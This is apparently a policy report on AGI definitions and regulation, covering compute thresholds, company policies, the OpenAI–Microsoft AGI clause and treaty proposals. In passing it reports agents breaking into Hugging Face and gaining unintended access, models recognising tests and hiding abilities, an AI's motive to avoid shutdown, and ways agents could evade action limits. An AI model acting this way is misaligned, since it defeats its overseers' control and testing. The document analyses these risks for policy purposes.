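Hacking is done entirely on computers, so fewer physical obstacles limit what a hacker can do with a model's knowledge. Newly disclosed software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's Threat Intelligence Group (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). By mid-November, the year's total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

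These figures measure the discovery of flaws, which also helps defenders, because software companies can repair the flaws they know about. The number of flaws that attackers use is a better guide to harm. Google counted 141 of these in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds.

Google's researchers attribute this rise mainly to attackers exploiting high-risk flaws quickly, and less to a large number of previously unknown ones. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. The researchers think attackers may be using language models to speed up this comparison. If a business takes 15 days to install a fix and attackers need 20 days to turn it into a working attack, the business is safe. If AI cuts those 20 days to 5, the business is exposed for 10 days, even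 though nobody has found a new flaw.

An attacker can do this with a narrow model that only answers questions. Autonomy lets the attacker operate at a larger scale, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Power in fewer human hands

Carlini's fear about surveillance is mostly that language models could make it cheaper. In 1900, a government that wanted to follow a dissident had to pay a team of people. Cameras and telephones later made it much cheaper to collect information, but governments still need people to make sense of some of it. A language model could read all of it. Using one would also remove a safeguard, since a human official might find the work repugnant and refuse, or tell a journalist.

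In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about armies and police. Even a totalitarian government depends on human soldiers, who can disobey orders or let a revolt succeed. A government with automated forces would not have to worry about soldiers refusing orders on grounds of conscience.

AI can monitor people without being AGI or having much autonomy, but it would need much broader abilities to replace most of a state's officials and soldiers. It could do either while perfectly obeying its owner. Current models refuse some requests, but whoever controls the weights can retrain a model to refuse fewer. A method that reliably kept an AI under its owner's control would reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but it would increase the danger from obedient AI if the owner were a tyrant.

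### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a slower process, in which people lose control of society even though no AI tries to seize it. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. About 60% of US output goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Companies need customers with wages, and governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies. If AI could do this work better and more cheaply, companies and states that kept people in charge would lose out to those that did not. People would lose their income and their bargaining power together.

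Economic growth could make the change hard to notice. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 12%. Workers would earn twice as much in total, so many might be content. But their share of income, and with it their influence over what the economy produces, would have fallen by four fifths. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the extreme version, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

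Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would make people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. They compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need less from their citizens and often answer to them less. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has stayed a democracy despite its oil wealth, so strong institutions can survive such revenue. Their own figures also showed no sign of the process starting, since labour's share of US output had been stable for over a century when they wrote. They would answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI might leave people no tasks to move on to.

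*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. That assumption may conflict with the rest of each scenario, because a society in which most people had lost their livelihoods might not be able to maintain the long supply chains that advanced chips depend on.

Kulveit and colleagues say that incremental improvements in AI would be enough to cause a gradual loss of human control. But the process they describe ends with machines outcompeting people in almost every role, which is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI. Thousands of specialised systems could fill those roles between them, so a law that took effect only when a single system qualified as AGI might never apply. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and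 caused by many agents. It concludes that preventing it would depend in large part on how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

### Should policymakers use the category at all?

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, thinks that AGI is an illusion that distorts policy. The project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) introduces the first version of his argument, which he later published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He traces fears of AGI to three fallacies: that a machine can have a general intelligence, that machines have human-like goals and a wish to survive, and that superior intelligence would bring unlimited power over the physical world and society.

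Mueller's first objection matters less than it seems, because several of the risks in the table don't depend on generality. The second doesn't address better arguments such as Cohen's, in which an AI's motive to avoid being switched off comes from its training, not from any likeness to people. The third is harder to answer, because Cohen's argument does depend on an advanced agent being able to achieve almost anything possible in principle.

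*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of a method, the products people build with it, and the slow adoption of those products. A new model is an invention, and it may take many years to change how a hospital or a law firm works.

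*AGI is not a milestone* applies this to AGI. The first atomic bomb was a real milestone, because nobody could doubt that it had worked and its use quickly affected the course of a war. The paper predicts that neither will be true of AGI. For example, no laboratory test can settle whether an AI can outperform medical researchers, because that depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients. The paper also distinguishes capability, which is what an AI can do, from power, which is what people allow it to affect. It argues that however capable AI becomes, people can choose to keep it under supervision, and businesses have good commercial reasons to do so.

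Some critics think that Narayanan and Kapoor accept more than they admit. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives being able to leave most of their big decisions to AI. According to the essay, it is hard to imagine such a system that would not be AGI or close to it. If that is right, the two sides differ less about what AI will be able to do than about how quickly people will hand decisions to it. Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that is not evidence against it.

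The break-ins of 2026 challenge the distinction between capability and power more seriously, because the agents used their skill to gain access that nobody had intended to give them. Commercial incentives had also evidently not yet led companies to supervise agents adequately, at least during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better containment is the kind of choice they want companies to make.

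Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, which can start using a model as soon as they have trained it. METR's October assessment of Anthropic found that AI had probably already sped up the company's research. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they might be wrong about self-improvement, and they recommend early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture this danger, because AGI could arrive long before or long after an AI can improve itself. That is a good reason for a regulator to monitor self-improvement directly.

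Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that are made worse by treating AGI as a goal. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word for different goals. Another is "generality debt", in which researchers rely on a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for. The other four are bad science, pretending that technical goals involve no values, adopting goals because of luck or incentives instead of merit, and excluding affected communities and other disciplines. They cite a reported agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, which is very different from the company's public definition.

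They grant that better definitions, such as the DeepMind levels, go some way towards solving these problems. But they think the term "AGI" has acquired so much cultural baggage that even careful researchers who use it will feed hype. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen with help from more kinds of people. Other researchers seem to share some of this caution. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* reports that 77% of experts polled by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence would prioritize an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI.

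Somebody who fears AGI could have given the same answer in that poll, since Yudkowsky and Soares also want researchers to stop pursuing it. The case against AGI as a goal is therefore not a reason for governments to ignore it, particularly while OpenAI and its competitors are trying to build it. The same case supports writing laws that name the abilities they cover, because a company could otherwise choose whichever definition of AGI suited it.

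### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the larger a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. This might justify discussing extinction, but it doesn't show whether the discussion crowds out concern for present harms such as biased algorithms and misinformation.

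*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

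The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline statistically significant result after correction for the number of tests. This would be consistent with a distraction effect, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. One borderline result is weak evidence because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and even if none were true, a 5% threshold without correction would produce three or four apparent effects by chance.

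*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in taking the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, which is unlike following the news for years. More importantly, they could rate every risk highly, whereas a legislature with limited time or a funder with a limited budget might have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says the experiments leave open how such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

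*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers some indirect evidence on institutions. It finds little support for the argument that existential risk distracts from immediate concerns, because attention to those concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of existential risk. But interest in AI as a whole grew over the same period. If a legislature went from 10 hearings on present harms to 15, while adding 15 on extinction, present harms would have gained attention but might still have received less than they would have without the extinction hearings.

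Campaigners who care about extinction may have reasons to talk about nearer harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their test of messages on 1,063 people supported this view. The two kinds of harm can also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggested that existing AI could affect the chance of catastrophes from other sources, and Kulveit and colleagues describe job loss as an early stage of the existential risk itself.

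## Where do existing laws and company policies draw the line?

The main rules for advanced AI in Europe and the United States start from a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can estimate this computation before training begins, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. Legislators have so far avoided making AGI a legal category, and they have mostly not based laws on particular abilities either.

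For a language model, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and C is the number of operations. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, applies this to Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, and gets about 4 × 10²⁵. That is four times the EU's threshold but less than half of California's, so the EU presumes that the model poses special risks while California's law on advanced models does not cover it.

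| Rule | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 | Does it mention AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Abilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | No |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 | No |
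| New York's RAISE Act | Closely follows California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| US federal testing framework | Leading models, with no published line | Voluntary, under a June 2026 order | Details not public |

### The EU's models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act has a category called "general-purpose AI models", which has a far lower bar than AGI despite the similar name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally include any model that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model with a billion weights can qualify. A model above the training threshold is still excluded if it can only transcribe speech, and one below it is included if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

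The EU AI Act places stricter duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists some of the factors the Commission must consider, including the model's size and training data.

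The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training starts. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The risks it must address include loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), so the law covers one of the main dangers people associate with AGI, though it doesn't use the term. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

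The law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission therefore expects the threshold to rise as AI improves, and a developer that used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model can argue that the model is no longer close to the most advanced. This keeps the class small, but it is a poor way to address some dangers, because a model that can help an expert make a virus is still dangerous after a rival releases a more capable model.

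The compute threshold has the opposite problem, because it stays fixed until somebody changes it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure dated from 2023 and tens of models would soon exceed it. A fixed threshold can also miss capable models. Shah and colleagues report that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a 2023 model that took 10²⁵ operations would take only about 4 × 10²³ three years later.

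The Commission can change the threshold, and its page on *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says it is under review. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) made that review a priority but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. That order makes sense if the urgent problem is that too many ordinary models exceed the threshold, but it does little about a dangerous model that stays below it.

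### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", and it comes closest to describing AGI when it requires them to be designed for "generality of output". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that this requirement is part of the law's definition of a "foundation model", which must also be trained on broad data, and that a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

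Every developer of frontier models must publish a report when it releases a new model, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have further duties. The main one is to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and govern their internal use of those models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The rule on internal use matters because a company could run a very capable AI for months before selling it.

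The law's definition of catastrophic risk (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) includes some harms that Glenn considers characteristic of AGI. It covers cases where a model evades its developer's control or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, if the resulting harm is large enough. California therefore already distinguishes a system's own actions from human misuse. But a developer has to plan for these risks only if its model has crossed the compute threshold.

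New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act used computing measures to decide which developers counted as large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments replaced these with a revenue test. Revenue is easy to check, and using it spares universities and start-ups, but it indicates what a company can afford, which may have little to do with how dangerous its AI is. The state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

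Both states could still lose some of this authority. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### A federal line that nobody has published

In June 2026, another federal order called for a "voluntary framework" that would let the government examine leading AI models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump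 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government is licensing models in practice.

This approach lets officials act on what a model does without waiting for it to cross a compute threshold, but developers and the public cannot tell where the line is. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials using an unpublished standard might catch a new kind of AI that no legislator foresaw, or they might ignore it because it didn't look like the models they knew.

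### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The leading companies' policies use capability thresholds, which apply when tests suggest that a model can do a specific dangerous thing, regardless of the resources used to train it. Anthropic, for example, has one threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November 2026 judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden leap in capability.

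All three companies have also written thresholds for AI that automates AI research. These come closest to the self-improving machine that Glenn calls AGI.

| Company and version of its policy | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
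| Anthropic, October 2024 | Does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Fits two years of average progress from 2018–2024 into one |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Does all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

An AI could cross most of these lines without being able to run a shop, so they do not require AGI in the broad sense. They also depend on quantities that are hard to measure. METR's October assessment of Anthropic estimated a speedup of between 1.3 and 3 times. That estimate is not directly comparable with the threshold in Anthropic's 2024 policy, because it used a later baseline. But such a wide range shows how hard it would be, even for evaluators with inside access, to tell whether a company had crossed a line set at "twice as fast".

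A threshold also matters only if crossing it has consequences. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Under its earlier policy, it would not train or release more dangerous models until the matching safeguards were ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. Critics cited this change among their objections in November, when more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

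SB 53 gives these policies some legal force, since California can penalize a large developer that doesn't follow the framework it publishes. But the company writes its own thresholds and can weaken them without penalty if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

### When AGI itself was the trigger

Legislators avoided making rules depend on AGI, but for almost seven years part of OpenAI and Microsoft's partnership depended on whether OpenAI had built it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this condition to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI itself.

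The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. The reported 2023 agreement therefore used the $100 billion profit test, a figure based on the maximum owed to OpenAI's earliest investors. Profit is easier to measure, but a company could earn that much by selling a popular chatbot, and might not earn it from a highly capable system that it kept in a laboratory.

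Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early (Fortune, 2025). The companies then added an independent panel to check any declaration. According to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), the panel's confirmation would end the revenue share and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Those research rights would expire in 2030 even without confirmation. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even if they were AGI.

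The new agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI itself. If it used OpenAI's technology before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which the companies set well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. A contract whose terms depended on AGI therefore also needed a compute threshold for the period before the panel had ruled.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. Two months later they abandoned both. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* confirms that the AGI clause is gone. Greg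 Brockman's remark in September about an AGI era therefore did not affect what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

This history is a warning to anyone who wants to write AGI into law. The party that would gain from declaring AGI had the power to do so, and the companies dropped the independent panel before it had to decide anything. With a safety law, the incentive would be reversed because a developer could avoid regulation by denying that its system was AGI. The companies could simply divide revenue by date instead, but a safety regulator has no such easy alternative because the danger of an AI depends on what it can do.

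### Two systems that do not exist yet

Suppose OpenAI trains a successor to Astra with 10²⁷ operations and lets it work as an agent for days at a time. Its training compute would be 100 times the EU's threshold and 10 times California's. OpenAI would notify the European Commission before training began, California would require a report when the model was released, and federal officials would probably ask to examine it. OpenAI's framework would require tests for dangerous abilities.

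None of these rules would necessarily limit how long the agent could run unsupervised. They mostly require the developer to look for risks, reduce them and report them. That could stop a dangerous release if the tests work, but a model that recognised when it was being tested could weaken most of these protections at once.

The other system is the one Byrnes fears in *Foom & Doom 1*. He guesses that training a new kind of AI to found and run companies could take 1,000 times less computation than training language models took in 2022. If those models took about 10²⁴ operations, his system would need about 10²¹. That is a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold, and a hundredth of the level at which the EU usually considers a model general-purpose. A gaming card that performed 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish the training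 in about four months, and ten cards would finish in less than two weeks.

| Rule | Larger language-model agent, 10²⁷ operations | Byrnes's system, 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered, with notice before training | Could be covered for its abilities, but compute would not trigger a notice |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Covered | Not covered |
| US federal action | Likely, since officials already watch the company | Possible, if officials learn that it exists |
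| Company frameworks | Covered by its developer's own policy | Covered only if its developer has such a policy |

The EU's law is the most flexible of these because a small model can still qualify through its abilities. However, the Commission would have to know about the model. As the guidelines interpret the law, a developer has to notify the Commission only when a model meets a compute-based test. If the Commission instead designates a model for its abilities, the developer's duties begin when the Commission informs it of that decision.

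Byrnes expects this to be too late. He thinks the new kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most two years, and possibly within a single training run, while its developers were still testing it. The EU's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that models they never release publicly may still fall under the law. The law could cover an AI that a company uses for its own work, but it is less clear that it would cover an experimental one.

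Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. A threshold of 10²¹ operations would apply to hobbyists with a few graphics cards, and regulators could hardly inspect them all. The Commission has also tried to exclude small research projects, which are the kind Byrnes worries about. After a public consultation, it changed its proposed threshold for general-purpose models, explaining that its earlier examples included small models from universities and non-profits that were not typical of what the law should cover.

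His estimate is a guess based on his opinions about how the brain computes, and nobody has built such a system. If such a system needed over 10,000 times as much computation as he thinks, it would cross the EU's line. LeCun's company could afford a training run that large. But a large world model that planned a robot's movements and produced no language or images might not meet the EU's usual test for a general-purpose model. The Commission could still include it under the exception for systems that can do many different tasks. In California, its developer might argue that it was not designed for generality of output.

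### Abilities that developers add after training

The compute thresholds have a weakness even if AI keeps developing from language models. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that rules focused on individual models will become less effective as more improvement happens outside the model. It describes three sources of these "non-model gains".

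A model can perform better by using more computation while it is working, either to write a longer chain of reasoning or to make many attempts and combine them. With one such technique, a model with only 4 billion weights matched OpenAI's o3-mini, a larger reasoning model. The technique did not change the smaller model's training computation, so a threshold that counts only training would still treat that model as weak.

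Better harnesses and tools can also make a model more capable after its developer has tested it. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Outsiders can build such systems too, often cheaply, and anyone can copy a design once it is public. The gap between Astra's ARC Prize scores with two different harnesses shows how much a developer's tests could miss if somebody later found a better harness.

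The third source is something the developer does not have, such as classified data or specialised equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, below the EU's threshold, might then perform some task as well as one trained with 10²⁷.

The EU's guidelines deal with part of this problem. They treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run through every later change by its developer, and the duty to assess risks continues throughout. But the developer cannot foresee everything that customers and criminals will build around it. Goemans and colleagues want to complement rules on models with rules for the companies that make them, the systems people build from them, the agents that act for users, and the data centres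 that rent out computing power. They admit that some of these added rules might prove impractical. Most would also do little about Byrnes's gaming-card scenario, which could happen without a large company or a rented data centre.

### Counting actions instead of operations

Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research proposes a regulatory trigger based on how long a sequence of actions an agent can take on its own, instead of on computation. He thinks training computation predicts the risks of ordinary language models fairly well, but not those of agents that get much of their ability from reasoning and planning while they work.

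He thinks adding a limit on computation during use would not fix this, because researchers know much less about how that computation affects ability. A regulator would also struggle to tell where one run ends and the next begins, since several copies of an agent can work on the same problem, an agent can save its results for later, and an agent that keeps learning makes training hard to separate from use.

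Osogami assumes that developers can identify and remove individual actions that are obviously harmful. A few harmless actions in a row are probably still safe, but nobody can be confident about a sequence of thousands or millions that an agent has optimised for a goal. In its simplest form, his rule lets an agent take T actions without supervision if people know that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions has a very low risk. Regulators could then extend the limit gradually. He would also allow longer sequences that closely resemble ones with a good safety record, so a factory controller that repeats the same few movements would not need constant supervision.

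This trigger fits the worry about long-term planning much better than a compute threshold does. It would apply to the two hypothetical systems, and also to a weak model turned into a capable agent. Regulators can't observe everything an agent affects in the world, but they wouldn't need to, because the agent's own software can record what it does.

For sequences of a given length, testers would need about 3 million independent runs without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance of one is below one in a million per run. Those runs would also have to resemble real use.

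Osogami's objection to measuring computation during use also applies to his own proposal. An agent limited to 100 actions could save its notes and let a new copy continue, or 1,200 agents could share the work through a message board, as OpenAI's did in July. Each sequence would look short unless the rule counted all the actions that served the same plan. A short sequence can also do serious damage, since uploading one malicious package takes only a few steps. A law would therefore need to limit what an agent can access as well as how long it can act. Regulators could impose both limits on OpenAI now, but they would have to find the gaming card running Byrnes's system before they could impose them on it.

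## Should AGI have rules of its own?

Some researchers and campaigners think limits on individual agents would not be enough, and want a law or treaty specifically for AGI or superintelligence. Such a rule needs a trigger, a list of what it forbids or requires, and someone to enforce it. It will also have downsides, which matter most if AGI turns out to be decades away. The main proposals differ on all four points, and some don't address one of them.

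### What the proposals would do

The panel that Glenn chaired published its report in May 2025. The UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former assembly presidents, convened the panel. The council can advise member states but cannot commit them to anything. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a post on the blog dw2, compares it to Britain's House of Lords. The panel's members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The panel defined AGI as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a broad range of tasks, and asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on it.

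Glenn describes four items for that session. An observatory would follow research on AGI and give governments early warnings. A certification system would verify that an AGI was under control and did not deceive people. A framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later protocols, would divide AGI into tiers of risk and draw red lines. Countries might set standards or require licences for some tiers, and build joint research facilities for riskier AGI. The UN would also study whether to create an agency like the one that inspects nuclear power. Glenn expects an AGI agency to have a harder job because AGI, unlike uranium, could rewrite its own code. He also wants every country to license AGI within its borders.

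If AGI is far off, the observatory could still be useful, but the certifiers would have nothing to certify. If AGI is close, the certifiers would need a reliable way to detect deception in a model that recognises when it is being tested, and nobody has one. Glenn does not explain what would determine an AGI's tier.

Bengio and colleagues propose a much narrower rule, which would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They are especially worried about reinforcement learners that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. Ordinary chatbots would stay legal, and so presumably would Cohen's agent in a sealed room, which cares only about the current episode. The ban would do little harm if nobody could build such a planner for decades. It would do much more if regulators read it broadly, because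 companies already use reinforcement learning to train agents for long jobs. An agent might hide its ability in tests, so regulators would have to judge whether it was "sufficiently capable" partly by the resources used to build it.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has worked out how governments might control those resources. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments must prohibit some AI, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, and manage powerful general AI, which he says already exists and will always involve grey areas. The prohibition would have to be international, because a company could escape a national one by moving.

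Aguirre would enforce these limits through specialised AI chips, which are expensive and very hard to make. The chips could carry security features like those that let a phone reject unapproved software. A regulator could make them work only in certain places, or connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. The regulator could also cap the speed at which a model runs, or license a fixed amount of computation at a time. If each licence covered 10²⁴ operations, a training run of 10²⁷ would need a thousand licences, and the regulator could stop it by withholding the next one. If AGI is far off, the world will have paid for secure chips and inspectors before it needed them, though people could keep using existing AI.

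MIRI's researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. *The Problem* (2024) argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, calls in *Time* for an outright ban on superintelligence. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

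A ban only on superintelligence would not restrict any existing system. But MIRI doubts that AI would stay near human level for long. In Go, AI took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. A ban would therefore have to stop development some way short of superintelligence. The earlier it stops development, the more safe and useful systems it might outlaw, including successors to Astra.

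OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes one school of thought that expects AI to spread like earlier technologies, giving society time to adapt, and another that expects superintelligence to develop and spread at an unprecedented speed. For AI "at around today's capability levels", OpenAI asks for minimal new regulatory burdens and no patchwork of rules from 50 states. It doubts that typical regulation could do much about superintelligence, and would have companies work closely with the executive branch and related agencies of several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

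OpenAI does not explain how to tell when to move from the first approach to the second. When it gave this advice in November 2025, it expected AI to make only very small discoveries in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones from 2028. Within a year it had released the Yang–Mills proof, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Without a fixed threshold, increasingly capable systems can still count as "today's" AI and remain under the light rules, which would suit a company that sells them. OpenAI does write that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it, but a rule about deployment might not stop a company from building such a system and using it for its own research.

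| Proposal | Trigger | What it forbids or requires | Who enforces it | Cost if AGI is far off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the UN council | AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks | Certification, licences and red lines | National licensing bodies, perhaps with a UN agency | Institutions with little to do |
| Ban on long-term planners | Planning over long periods far better than people | No building, and control of the necessary resources | Governments | Small if regulators read it narrowly |
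| Limits through chips | A runaway to superintelligence | No such runaway, and management of other powerful AI | Governments acting together | Locks and inspections for AI chips |
| Ban on superintelligence | Superintelligence, or work that comes close to it | No development | Governments | Depends on the safety margin |
| OpenAI's two approaches | None stated | Light rules now, close coordination later | Executive agencies of several countries | Very small |

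If AGI is decades away, a harsh rule with a precise trigger may do less harm than a mild rule with a vague trigger. A ban on something nobody can build would waste some officials' time, while a vague licensing rule could burden thousands of companies whose products are harmless.

### What governments have done so far

No government had adopted any of these proposals as a whole by early December 2026. The General Assembly did create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is separate from the panel that Glenn chaired. Bengio, who belongs to both, chairs the scientific panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its 40 members released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subject areas, which include economics, security and human rights but not AGI.

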